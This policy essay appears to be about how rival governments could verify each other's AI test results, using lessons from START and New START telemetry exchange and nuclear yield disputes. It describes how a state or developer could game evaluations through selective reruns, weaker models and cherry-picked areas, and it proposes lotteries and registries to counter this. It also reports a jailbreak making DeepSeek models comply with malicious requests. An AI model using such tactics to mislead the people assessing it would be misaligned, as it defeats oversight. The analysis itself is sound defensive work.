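- the point in training at which the developer measured the loss;
- scores from the finished model, with the tools and number of attempts used.

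The record should include the measurement point, which is easy to overlook. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warned that a developer could make its model's loss look worse without harming the finished product, for example by changing the settings late in pretraining. Customers do not pay for low loss, so this would cost the developer almost nothing.

The scores from the finished model also need interpretive data. The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe an index that gives each model an ability and each test a difficulty, to put models that took different tests on one scale. Anthropic's version uses hundreds of tests, mostly internal, and a foreign government could not recalculate its scores without the results on those internal tests. A companion page, *Epoch AI*, cautions against comparing Anthropic's scores directly with the public ones. Anthropic put its Claude Fable 5.2 at 179.4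 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 176.4, but tested Claude in its best internal configuration and the OpenAI model only in its public one. That difference could account for some or all of Claude's three-point lead.

### Reading a METR time horizon

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, looks easier to understand. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. On 20 November, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

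A minister might take this to mean that the model can do 27 hours of any skilled work without help. It means that the model fails half of the 27-hour tasks in one particular collection. How well it does on shorter tasks depends on how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. A common way to describe this is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ),

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and k sets the steepness. With h at 27 hours and k at 1, the model would complete 80 per cent of tasks that take a person about 7 hours. With k at 0.5, it would manage 80 per cent only on tasks of about 1.7 hours. For a government wondering whether a rival can leave AI systems to work unsupervised, that is a large difference.

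The human times matter just as much. Suppose METR hired capable programmers who had never seen the software, and they took 27 hours on a task its usual maintainers could finish in nine. The horizon would be a third as long if it were measured against the maintainers. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of three equals almost six months of progress.

A foreign government would therefore need

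- the tasks, or a representative sample, and the number of tasks near the 27-hour mark;
- the qualifications of the people tested, how well they knew the software, and how the testers counted tasks that people gave up on;
- every model's result on every task, so that analysts could fit the curve themselves;
- the tools, number of attempts, and limits on time and computation;
- the scoring method, with the failed and dropped runs;
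- the models and dates behind the 3.6-month figure.

The last item would help explain a discrepancy in the headline numbers. Going from one hour to 27 takes about 4.75 doublings. Over the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026, that is one every 4.2 months, not the reported 3.6. This need not be a mistake, since the 27-hour result comes from a new set of tasks, the one-hour figure is rounded, and METR may have fitted its trend to a different period. But a government that calculated the pace from the two published points would underestimate the reported pace.

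The tasks would also help analysts judge what a longer horizon means. The forum post *anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* argued, before the release of GPT-5 in 2025, that METR's longer tasks also demanded more specialised knowledge. Its short tasks included web searches, while the long ones included programming for machine learning. A rising horizon could therefore reflect better knowledge of machine learning as well as the ability to keep going for longer. METR has since added harder tasks, and analysts would have to look at them to judge how strongly the criticism applies.

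### A complaint rule for AI records

Before START entered into force, each side could check whether it was able to read the other's telemetry tapes. Two states exchanging AI results could run a similar check using a model that anyone can download. Each would run the agreed test on the model and send the other a complete record. The receiving state would rescore the answers and then repeat the test on its own copy of the model. If the model scored 61 in one state's test and 40 in the other's, they would know that the instructions were missing something, and they could find it without revealing anything about their own best systems.

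After that, a complaint procedure based on START's could work as follows:

1. The providing state delivers the full record within 30 days of the test.
2. The receiving state has 14 days to complain in writing. It must name the file, task or attempt that is missing, unreadable or inconsistent with the reported score.
3. The providing state has 14 days to send the missing material, explain the problem or rerun the affected tasks on the same version of the model, which it must keep for this purpose.
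4. If the two still disagree, the complaint goes to a joint commission, and until they settle it neither state treats the result as delivered.

The proposed deadlines add up to 58 days, compared with 155 under START's amended limits, which allowed 65 days for delivery, 45 for a complaint and 45 for the answer. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of about 2.7 in 155 days, so a dispute on START's schedule might end after the result had lost most of its interest. Governments could find the shorter deadlines tight, because officials would have to check the record for secrets before sending it.

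The procedure should work well for disputes about the contents of the record. If the providing state reports five attempts per task and the files contain four, it has to produce the fifth or admit that it is missing. If its scoring program gives 58 instead of the reported score when the receiving state runs it on the recorded answers, one of the two states has made an error that their experts can trace. The receiving state could also fairly complain about a vague description of a tool, like the American description of the Trident's modulation method, and ask for a working copy instead of a better description.

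Many AI systems give different answers when they repeat a task, so a system that scores 61 on a test might score 58 or 63 on a rerun. The states should agree beforehand how large a difference requires an explanation. They could base this limit on repeated runs of the downloadable model and adjust it if the real systems' scores varied more.

Even a perfect record would not settle other disagreements. The receiving state might suspect that the providing state had tested a weaker model than its best, or had invented the logs, and rescoring could not settle that. The two might also disagree about whether a test of hacking in a practice network is good evidence about attacks on a real power station. The record would partly help with a dispute over elicitation, meaning how well the testers drew out the model's abilities. If the log shows that the testers gave the model no web browser, the receiving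 state can ask for a rerun with one, but it cannot tell from the log how much better the model might have done.

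## Choosing which tests are shared: the New START quota and its end

The receiving state learns very little from a complete, readable record of a test if the providing state picked a test that showed nothing new. START mostly avoided this problem by covering almost every flight. Under New START, each state shared recordings from only a few launches a year and chose those launches itself.

### Russia's objection and the bargain of 2010

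START's telemetry rule was the same for both states, but by 2009 they were testing different things. The United States was rebuilding existing missiles such as the Trident II, while Russia was developing new ones such as the RS-24, a mobile ICBM. The Arms Control Association's *START Stalls; Talks Continue* (2010) reports that Russian officials considered the rule burdensome and unequal. The United States was also testing interceptors, rockets meant to shoot down incoming missiles, and START did not require it to share data from those tests.

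Russia had a point, because after fifteen years of START recordings its analysts could learn little from another Trident II flight, and data on how a Russian missile accelerates might help American engineers design a defence against it. An American could reply that a state developing new missiles has more to explain, and that its rival needs the data most while those missiles are new.

In January 2010 President Obama's national security adviser, James Jones, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral Mike Mullen, went to Moscow. The Congressional Research Service, relying on press reports, dates the start of a settlement to that visit. By early February the Russians had reportedly agreed to share some flight-test data, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Near “Finish Line,” Timing Unclear* (2010). In return, the United States dropped its demand for a general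 ban on encryption. Russia did not get interceptor data, because New START excluded missiles built and tested solely to hit objects not on the Earth's surface.

It is hard to judge how much the United States gave up. Unnamed sources told the press that new, mostly classified tracking technologies could supply the same information without Russian help. But American negotiators asked for telemetry throughout the talks, so they presumably still valued the recordings.

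### From the launch notice to the recording

Article IX of New START provided that the two states would exchange telemetry by mutual agreement and "on a parity basis". Part Seven of the treaty's Protocol defined parity as an equal number of launches, up to five per state in a calendar year. The quota did not depend on how many missiles a state had launched or how new they were.

The exchange went through five steps:

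1. Before a launch, the testing state notified the other. If it might later share the flight, it also gave the radio frequencies and modulation methods, and it could not encrypt or jam the data that it might hand over.
2. If it had no intention of sharing the flight, it could leave out the frequencies and hide the data however it liked.
3. Early the next year, the two states met in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's forum for practical questions and disputes, and agreed on a number of launches. They originally had 65 days from 1 January to meet and later extended this to 120.
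4. Each state decided which of its own launches to share.
5. Both states delivered their recordings at the same time, no later than 60 days after the commission's decision.

The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* calls the flights in the first step a "pool of candidate launches". Putting a flight in the pool did not commit a state to sharing the data. A state could also later decide to offer data it had encrypted during a flight, since it would have its own readable copy.

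A rival could learn more from the pool than from the shared tests alone. If Russia named three candidates in a year and later shared one, American ships and aircraft could try to record all three, because Russia had to leave their signals unencrypted and had announced the frequencies. The United States would receive an official recording, and the description needed to read it, for only one.

The recordings were also harder to interpret than START's. The testing state still had to explain the format and encoding, but it no longer had to supply an acceleration profile or say which readings showed acceleration and separation. The commission could agree to exchange less than a full recording. The rules were stricter in one respect, because a state had to supply a complete set of interpretive data for each launch and could not refer back to an earlier flight.

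The exchange was slow. On 19 February 2013 the commission decided that each state would share one launch from 2012, so the recordings were due by 20 April. If a state chose a launch from the first week of January 2012, the data could be more than fifteen months old on arrival. The receiving state then had 180 days to complain about the interpretive data, and the providing state had 60 days to answer. A dispute could last until mid-December 2013, almost two years after the flight.

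### One launch a year

The US Department of Defense has published eight decisions by the Bilateral Consultative Commission on telemetry exchange, dated from February 2012 to April 2019. Each provides for one launch per state, and together they cover launches from 5 February 2011, the day the treaty entered into force, to the end of 2018. Each state therefore agreed to share eight launches out of a possible 40. The published list stops there, but the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) describes the same pattern of only one exchange a year in practice.

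The commission worked by agreement, so the number of tests shared could not exceed what the more reluctant state would accept. If the United States had wanted five and Russia one, the number would have been one. Neither government had to explain its preference in public.

The decisions do not name the missiles. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Land and Sea Exchange* reported that the State Department's announcement about the 2012 launches mentioned only an ICBM or a submarine-launched missile from each country. The commission's work was confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether Russia ever shared a flight of a new type.

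### Eight launches, three of a new type

Critics of New START said Russia would hand over data on ageing missiles and encrypt its tests of new ones. In *New START* (2010), a Heritage Foundation report, opponents calling themselves the New START Working Group complained more broadly that the treaty's verification was less rigorous than START's. They found this especially worrying because verification needs to be more reliable when there are fewer warheads.

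The administration replied that no limit in the treaty depended on telemetry. This was a good answer to the fear that Russia would use the rule to cheat, but it did little to rebut the charge that the data would be uninteresting, since a state learns most from recordings of unfamiliar missiles.

Much depends on who chooses the launches to be shared. Suppose that Russia launches eight missiles in a year, five of old types and three of a new one. If the two states draw one launch at random, the chance that it is of the new type is three in eight, or 37.5 per cent. If they draw five, only one of the 56 possible combinations consists entirely of old missiles, so the chance of getting at least one launch of the new type is 1 − 1/56, or about 98 per cent.

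| Launches shared | Chance of a new type, drawn by lot | Assurance of a new type if the owner chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | None |
| 2 | 64% | None |
| 3 | 82% | None |
| 4 | 93% | None |
| 5 | 98% | None |

The owner can fill even the largest quota with old missiles. Only a quota of six would force it to include a new one. In general, if a state makes N launches, m of them of a new type, and the two states draw k by lot, the chance of getting at least one of the new type is

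1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a.

A lottery would have been useful even if it had selected only one launch a year. If Russia had made the same eight launches every year for eight years, the chance of drawing a new type of missile at least once would have been 1 − (5/8)⁸, again about 98 per cent. The United States might have waited several years for that recording, but new missiles stay in service for decades.

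New START used the opposite method to check warheads. Up to ten times a year, inspectors could visit a base and count the warheads on one missile. They picked the missile after the host had given them a list of how many warheads each missile at the base carried. A host who wanted to hide extra warheads on one of ten missiles had to write down a false number without knowing which missile the inspectors would choose. A treaty limit depended on these warhead counts. No limit depended on telemetry, and there the negotiators let the country that owned the missiles choose which tests to share.

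The two states would have had difficulty applying the inspection method to telemetry. If they had drawn lots after the year's launches, any launch could have been chosen. Leaving them all unencrypted would have meant returning to START's ban on encryption, since the United States could have recorded every signal, not just those from the launches drawn. Russia could instead have encrypted everything and supplied readable recordings of the launches drawn. That would have protected the other launches, but the United States would have had no readable signal of its own to compare with the recordings.

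### How the exchange ended

The treaty remained in operation through the first months of the war in Ukraine. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War* (2022) reported that the two governments were still exchanging data on their forces that spring, although inspections had been on hold since the pandemic. In August Russia refused an American inspection. It then postponed the commission's meeting in Cairo a day before it was due to begin at the end of November. The deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, gave technical and political reasons, including the war, and insisted that this was "not a cancellation, but a postponement", according to the Arms Control Association.

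President Putin announced the suspension of New START in February 2023, and the law putting it into effect followed on 28 February, TASS reports. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's numerical limits but stopped sending the data and notifications the treaty required. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) states that the United States proposed an emergency meeting of the commission in March 2023 and that Russia promptly rejected it.

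Washington considered the suspension legally invalid and first responded by withholding its regular data update. On 1 June it also stopped sending the treaty's notifications, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors and announced that it would not provide telemetry. The US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) explains that the commission had to agree each year on how many launches to exchange telemetry for, that Russia refused to meet, and that the treaty did not oblige the United States to hand over data unilaterally. The document describes all these measures as reversible.

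The yearly decision had made the exchange easy to stop. START obliged each state to hand over its tapes after every flight, but under New START neither had to hand over anything until both governments agreed on a number. The State Department found that Russia had violated its duty to discuss the matter and reach a decision, but a duty to agree is hard to enforce, and the two states exchanged no telemetry in 2024 either.

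New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe its main limits for another year if the United States did the same. In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), Lewis and Stein mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'best' became the enemy of the good", 2026) that there was no dialogue. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and a source told the newspaper that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals.

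A return to exchanging telemetry looks distant. In Shenzhen that November, the three countries' presidents announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but it has no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and Putin said their declaration set no ambitious goals.

Missile launch notices outlasted the exchange of recordings. A separate 1988 agreement requires the two countries to announce launches of ICBMs and submarine-launched missiles, and a 1989 agreement covers major exercises of their strategic forces. The United States kept sending both kinds of notice after it stopped sending other notices, and according to TASS the two governments agreed in June 2023 to continue. On the day New START expired, the Russian military analyst Igor Korotchenko still thought it necessary to call for launch notices to continue,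 in TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026).

The launch notices may have lasted because they had their own agreements, which would be a reason to keep an exchange of AI results separate from any treaty on chips or weapons. A simpler explanation is that both states need them, because an unannounced missile launch can look like an attack. A missing telemetry tape poses no such immediate danger. An AI agreement could at least avoid New START's other weakness by fixing how many results the states must share every year unless both agree to change the number. A government could still withdraw, but the exchange would not lapse merely because a committee had not met.

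### Results picked from an unknown number

American satellites and radars can detect a long-range missile launch whether or not Russia announces it. In the example with eight launches, American analysts would know that Russia had shared telemetry from one. Even without data from the other seven, they could probably tell that some involved unfamiliar missiles.

A government that receives an AI test result has no such count. Suppose that two states promise not to deploy any system that solves more than 50 per cent of the tasks in a hacking test. One of them has a system that can solve 55 per cent. On any 100 tasks drawn from a large pool, the system has about an 18 per cent chance of scoring 50 or less through bad luck. If its testers secretly run it on ten different sets of 100 tasks, the chance of getting at least one score under the ceiling is about

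1 − 0.82¹⁰ ≈ 0.86.

A state can run an AI test ten times and hand over a complete and genuine record of the run it prefers. The receiving state could rescore every answer and find nothing wrong. Ten missile launches would be expensive and the rival would see them all, but ten runs of an AI test may take only a few days of computing.

A state can lower a score much further than chance would by testing a weaker model or giving it fewer tools. It can also choose which areas to report. If a model is dangerous in three of 20 areas and its owner has to share results from five, the owner can leave out all three if free to choose which five to share. Picking the five by lottery would include at least one dangerous area about 60 per cent of the time.

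### Registering tests in advance

Medical journals deal with a similar problem by asking researchers to register a clinical trial before enrolling the first patient, so that other doctors can see if its results never appear. Two states could register AI tests with a joint commission in the same way. Before each test, the providing state would record the model, the tasks or the method of drawing them, the tools and the number of attempts. It would also record a deadline for delivering the results, and failing to deliver them would be a breach.

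New START's launch notices made it a little harder for a state to show only its successes, because it had to decide whether to put a flight in the pool before it knew how the flight would go. But it could still drop the flight from the pool the following year, after studying the data. A registry of AI tests would need to rule out such withdrawals.

Registration cannot stop a state from rehearsing a test privately, perhaps ten times, and registering it only when it likes the results. The two governments could make rehearsals less useful by drawing fresh tasks after registration from a pool the testers had not seen. Luck in a rehearsal would then not predict luck in the registered test. But the rehearsals would still show which of the state's models was weakest, and the state could register that one.

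Registering models as well as tests would therefore help. Each state could list every model trained with more than an agreed amount of computation, along with the date training began, and all listed models would be open to testing. Counting chips would provide a rough check on the list. If a large training run takes 10,000 advanced chips 90 days, as in the earlier example, a state with 100,000 such chips could complete about 40 of these runs a year if it used the chips for nothing else. If it registered only two models, its rival could reasonably ask how it had used the rest of its chips.

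The chips might have been used to serve customers or run experiments, so the count would give only a maximum. It would also miss the changes that developers make after the main training run, which need less computing power. One large model can be the basis for dozens of versions with different skills, and estimating chips would not show how many there are. The registry would need a rule that made every version of a listed model open to testing, whether or not the developer had listed it separately.

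### Drawing lots for AI results

The inspection method, in which the host declares everything and the visitor then picks, is a better model for AI than New START's telemetry quota. Suppose a state has six models on the register and the agreement covers ten tests. The state would first report a score for each model on each test, 60 scores in all. The two states would then draw lots to choose which scores needed a full record with logs.

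If the state had falsified six of the 60 scores, a draw of three would include at least one false score about 27 per cent of the time. A draw of ten would do so about 68 per cent of the time. A state that considered cheating would have to invent logs for every false score or accept that risk. A draw would not prove that a selected score was false, but it would stop the state from choosing to document only the honest scores.

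Two governments that distrust each other can draw lots without a neutral referee. To pick one of eight results, for example, each writes a number from one to eight and seals it in an envelope. They open both envelopes and add the numbers, subtracting eight if the total is more than eight. If one wrote six and the other five, the total is eleven and they take the third result. If either government picks its number at random, every result is equally likely, so the other cannot steer the outcome.

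States should also find a lottery easier to accept for AI tests than they would have for missile tests. If every missile flight had been eligible for the draw, every unencrypted signal would have been exposed to interception. AI tests broadcast nothing, so a state could enter all its tests in the draw, reveal their scores, and share full records only for the tests selected. The remaining records would stay on its own computers.

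A lottery makes selection fair only among the models that the owner has put on the register. A foreign government knows about the internal models at the end of OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves because the companies chose to mention them. To discover others, it would need a spy, a whistleblower or a right to inspect data centres.

### The leader and the follower

President Trump wants to preserve American leadership in AI. An American negotiator who believed the United States was ahead could make the argument Russia made in 2010, that under an equal rule the side with the newer technology gives away more. American companies would be revealing what the most advanced systems can do, while the other side might be sharing results that American systems had reached a year earlier.

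The follower also has something to lose, because the leader could learn from the follower's low score that it has time to spare, and might then relax or press its advantage more readily. If the leader scores high, the follower learns that a particular ability is possible and worth pursuing. Both governments may therefore have reasons to resist sharing, but an equal number of results will rarely be equally valuable to both.

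The value of a result depends on how much the receiving state already knew. Suppose one country's companies publish their best models for download. Its rival can test them and may already know that the best one scores between 38 and 42, so an official score of 40 adds almost nothing. If the rival keeps its own best models private, outsiders may know only that they score between 40 and 90, and they would learn much more from an official score of 80. In this case the more secretive state gives up more information, whichever state is ahead.

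Negotiators could reduce the leader's exposure by delaying the exchange. A six-month delay would give companies time to release a model before its results went to a foreign government. But at the pace METR measured, with time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the best system would by then handle tasks about three times as long as the shared results showed. Under New START's schedule, data could be more than fifteen months old. With that delay, the difference would be about twentyfold, and the data would be useless for avoiding surprise.

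States could instead report a range, such as a score between 50 and 75, and withhold the exact figure and the logs. This would hide small improvements that matter to competing companies but still show a large jump. It would not work for a ceiling, where a few points can decide whether a model is legal. The receiving state could also do much less to check the score without the logs.

The follower might also give something in return for the leader's data, as the United States did in 2010. It could offer results from more of its own models, or let the leader draw a larger share of the follower's results by lot. The two sides would then exchange unequal numbers of results in the hope of making the value of the data more equal, and each government would have to defend the deal against critics at home who counted only the numbers.

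An equal rule would be easier to accept if neither government could be sure of staying ahead. Russia had the new missiles in 2010, but the United States has since begun developing a new ICBM, the Sentinel. If New START's exchange had lasted, Washington would have been the one to decide whether to include a new missile's first flights in the pool.

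## Checking that the shared results are true

Drawing lots stops a state from choosing which results to hand over, but the state could still forge the ones drawn. Forging a missile telemetry tape was risky because the other side could check it against its own records. It had usually recorded part of the same broadcast and tracked the missile with radars, ships, aircraft and satellites. Nobody outside the data centre observes an AI test, so the other state would have no such records to check the results against.

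### What a forged tape had to match

START protected these outside observations by barring each side from destroying, blinding or jamming the other's monitoring systems, according to the American government's analysis of the treaty, which the Federation of American Scientists has posted online. The treaty also banned concealment at test ranges that impeded verification.

By the late 1970s the United States could watch a Soviet missile test with many systems. *SALT II* (1979), a paper from Ohio State University's Mershon Center, describes what each system measured. The table's last column gives an example of a false claim that each could have helped expose.

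| System | What it measured | False claim it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites that intercept radio signals | The telemetry itself | Readings changed or deleted on the tape |
| Radars with a direct view of the missile | Path, acceleration, size and shape | Wrong acceleration figures |
| Early-warning satellites | Heat from the exhaust | A wrong launch time |
| Ships near the target area | Number and weight of re-entry vehicles | Missing warheads |

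Take the missile from the earlier throw-weight example. Its last stage burned 50 kilograms of fuel a second, the exhaust left at 2,800 metres per second, and the empty stage weighed 1,000 kilograms. Suppose that its true throw-weight is 3,000 kilograms and the testing state wants the tape to show 2,500. The speed that a stage gains is

Δv = v · ln(m₀ / m₁),

where v is the exhaust speed, m₀ is the mass at the start and m₁ is the mass at the end. In its last 20 seconds of burning, the real missile goes from 5,000 kilograms to 4,000 and gains about 625 metres per second. The missile on the forged tape goes from 4,500 to 3,500 and gains about 704. A difference of 80 metres per second would carry the warheads roughly 250 kilometres further on a 6,000-kilometre flight, and American ships and radars could see where they actually came down. The forger would have to alter other readings to hide the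 mismatch, without knowing which parts of the original broadcast the Americans had recorded.

Radar and interception could detect different kinds of deception. A state could have supplied a genuine tape with a false conversion factor, so that a reading of 200 appeared to mean 40 metres per second squared when it meant 35. The tape would have matched every intercepted signal, and only an independent measurement of the missile's motion, such as radar tracking, could have shown that the conversion factor was wrong.

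Neither check worked for readings that the missile never broadcast, such as those that START let a re-entry vehicle store in a capsule while plasma blocked its signal. The other side could compare the tape of these readings only with what the vehicle broadcast before and after that phase, including a playback of some stored readings. The testing state could have falsified the readings it did not play back, but they would still have had to fit the genuine ones on either side. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information* explains that a vehicle could not play anything back if it hit the ground while plasma still surrounded it, and that no state had to install a transmitter just for this purpose.

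### The loss of the Iranian listening posts

A state can lose its means of checking for reasons unrelated to its rival. The CIA had run a listening post at the Shah of Iran's hunting palace since the late 1950s and opened a second in 1964, according to The Space Review's *Lazy Cat on a mountaintop*. The second was much closer to Tyuratam, the Soviet launch site in Kazakhstan, than American stations in Turkey were. The Americans abandoned both posts during the Iranian revolution in early 1979, a few months before Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II.

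Time's *Spies in the Sky* (1979) reported that the posts, together with satellites, had monitored most Soviet missile tests and helped reveal each missile's length, diameter and launch-weight. The treaty's five per cent rule on new missiles depended on these quantities. The stations in Turkey were older and farther away, and high ground blocked their view.

Senator Jake Garn said nothing could make up for the loss before 1984. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown partly agreed. According to The Press' *Doubt over S.A.L.T* (1979), he confirmed leaked CIA estimates that a full recovery could take up to five years. But he thought the United States could regain enough capability in about a year to verify SALT II adequately. According to The New York Times' *Brown Sees Pact to Curtail Arms Verifiable by '80* (1979), he reasoned that each new Soviet missile would need about 20 test flights over several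 years, and that American analysts could miss some of them because they would judge the missile on the whole series.

Brown had a point. In the earlier SS-25 example, analysts who could only estimate a missile's acceleration had an uncertainty of about 350 kilograms in its throw-weight, while the treaty allowed a change of 125. If they missed ten flights out of 20, and their errors on the other ten were independent, averaging would reduce the uncertainty to

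350 / √10 ≈ 110 kilograms.

But analysts who misjudge the weight of the empty stage make the same mistake on every flight, and averaging does nothing to remove it.

The Carter administration also released secret data to calm the Senate. The data showed that the United States had tracked an SS-18 from Tyuratam to Kamchatka that April without the Iranian posts, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. bid to ease S.A.L.T. fears*. This gave some assurance that the United States could detect flights and follow their paths, but less that it could measure throw-weight, which is harder to do from a distance.

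Senator John Glenn was not satisfied and considered asking for advance notice of every Soviet ICBM test, so that American ships and aircraft could be in position. State Department officials expected the Soviets to refuse. START later required each side to give notice of its test flights, along with information that helped the other side collect the telemetry.

The Mershon Center's researchers thought that critics were confusing military intelligence with verification, which requires less. To field a secret new missile, they argued, the Soviet Union would have to hide its development, testing, production and deployment. Even if the United States had only a 50 per cent chance of noticing each stage, the chance of missing all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. This is a good argument about secret missiles, though it assumes that hiding one stage does not make the next easier to hide. It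 does not help with a missile like the SS-25, because the Americans had seen that missile but could not weigh it.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (October 1979) made a similar distinction. It found that the United States could monitor most of SALT II's numerical limits with high or high-to-moderate confidence. Monitoring the limits on what weapons could do was "a far more difficult task", and for some provisions confidence was low. The committee still concluded that the treaty made monitoring easier, because without it the Soviet Union could conceal as much as it liked.

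If START had existed in 1979, its tapes would have made up for some of the lost data. But a state that has lost its own receivers is also less able to check the tapes, so states that exchange records still need independent monitoring.

### Measuring a nuclear explosion together

In the dispute over underground nuclear tests, the United States had plenty of data and could not agree on what it meant. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in 1974, limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismic stations around the world could easily detect an explosion that large, according to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*. The difficulty was to convert the size of the seismic waves into the energy released, called the yield. Analysts used the formula

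M = A + B · log₁₀ q + c,

where M is the measured magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B come from past explosions of known yield. The last term, c, corrects for local geology.

The Americans derived their formula from tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Hot rock deep beneath both sites weakens seismic waves. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan carries waves better, so an explosion there looked larger than an equal one in Nevada. The United States had already seen how large this effect could be in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for Longshot, an 80-kiloton American explosion in Alaska.

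A small disagreement about c matters a great deal. The American values of A and B are secret, but suppose that B is 0.8. An error of 0.1 in the correction then changes the estimated yield by a factor of

10^(0.1 / 0.8) ≈ 1.33,

enough to make a legal explosion of 150 kilotons look like an illegal one of 200.

The seismologists Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes concluded that the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 were all close to 150 kilotons. Their paper, *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves*, used waves that travel along the earth's surface to calibrate the waves that pass through the hot or cold rock below. People who thought the Soviet Union was cheating put its largest tests at between 260 and 800 kilotons, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*.

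The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* complained that the Carter administration had introduced such a correction in 1977 instead of challenging Moscow, and that tests which had looked like 300 kilotons then counted as legal. The timing was awkward, but Longshot, an American test whose yield the United States knew, had shown the need for a correction twelve years earlier. Even with the best correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the 150-kiloton limit. Van der Vink and Paine point out that random error would produce such results. If a state set off every explosion at exactly 150 kilotons, about half the estimates would be too high.

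The treaty's original protocol called for each side, after ratification, to give the other the yields of two explosions at each geologically distinct test site, which would have allowed both to calibrate their formulas. But the United States did not ratify the treaty, and the two sides did not exchange the data until June 1988. The Federation of American Scientists had argued in 1984 that the best way to settle the dispute was to ratify it and get the data.

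The Reagan administration preferred to measure explosions at the test site. Its method, CORRTEX, relied on the shock wave that an explosion sends through the surrounding rock. As Lamb explains, the wave's initial speed increases with the yield. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole near the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Pulses sent down the cable bounce back from the crushed end, so their round-trip time shows how much cable is left. If a pulse travels at 240 metres per microsecond and its round trip becomes 0.05 microseconds shorter, the wave has crushed another 6 metres of cable.

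In the same rock, an explosion eight times as powerful produces the same shock at about twice the distance. The yield therefore varies with roughly the cube of the distance, so a 5 per cent error in the distance between bomb and cable produces an error of about 16 per cent in the yield. The method requires foreign technicians to work beside a nuclear weapon, which is far more intrusive than recording seismic waves from abroad. *Test ban compliance* reports the argument that this intrusion was justified because remote seismic estimates were not accurate enough. Van der Vink and Paine reply that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty because they wanted to go on testing.

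The two governments tried the method in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. On 17 August a Soviet team measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September an American team measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The host took its own measurements each time, and both sides recorded the seismic waves. The experiment showed that each could bring instruments to the other's test site and get a usable reading. Seismologists could also compare their estimate of the Kazakhstan explosion's yield with measurements both governments had made at close range. Sykes and another seismologist, Göran Ekström, found that the seismic estimate agreed closely with those measurements.

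In 1990 the two governments completed new verification rules that allowed both methods, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September. Better relations between Washington and Moscow helped. Even so, another decade of remote monitoring would probably not have ended the dispute, because each camp could have kept choosing its own correction.

### Checking AI results without interception

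Arms inspectors generally check physical things. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked alike from outside, so inspectors measured the neutrons from their warheads to tell them apart. Trained experts on both sides could check the readings against an agreed standard. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no comparable method exists for detecting what harm an AI system might do.

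States have some ways to monitor AI from a distance. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, suggests that governments will monitor electricity use, chips and the online services through which companies sell access to models. The paper examines 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015 and finds ten clauses protecting national technical means, all in bilateral treaties. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could include a similar clause. But a power meter can show only that a data centre is busy, not that a model scored 61 on a hacking test, and the test may use too little electricity to stand out.

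### Testing the models that a rival has released

A government can rerun a test itself if it can obtain the model. In September 2025 the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation published the results of 19 tests on three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American models. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When the center used a common method of getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

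Anyone can download those DeepSeek models, so Beijing could repeat the American tests, and Washington could do the same with any score that Beijing reported for them. How small a lie this would expose depends on the number of tasks. If a state reports 61 on 100 tasks and its rival uses a fresh 100, chance alone could produce a gap of about 14 points. With 1,000 tasks each, the margin falls to about

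2 · √(2 · 0.61 · 0.39 / 1,000) ≈ 0.04,

or four points.

Rerunning a test is harder when a company keeps its model on its own servers and sells access over the internet. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that outsiders could still repeat the test through this service and see whether the model performs about as well as the one tested earlier. But the company can replace the model overnight or refuse a customer. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so a Chinese government tester would have to reach them indirectly, while an American tester can download many Chinese models. An agreement could guarantee each government's testers an account.

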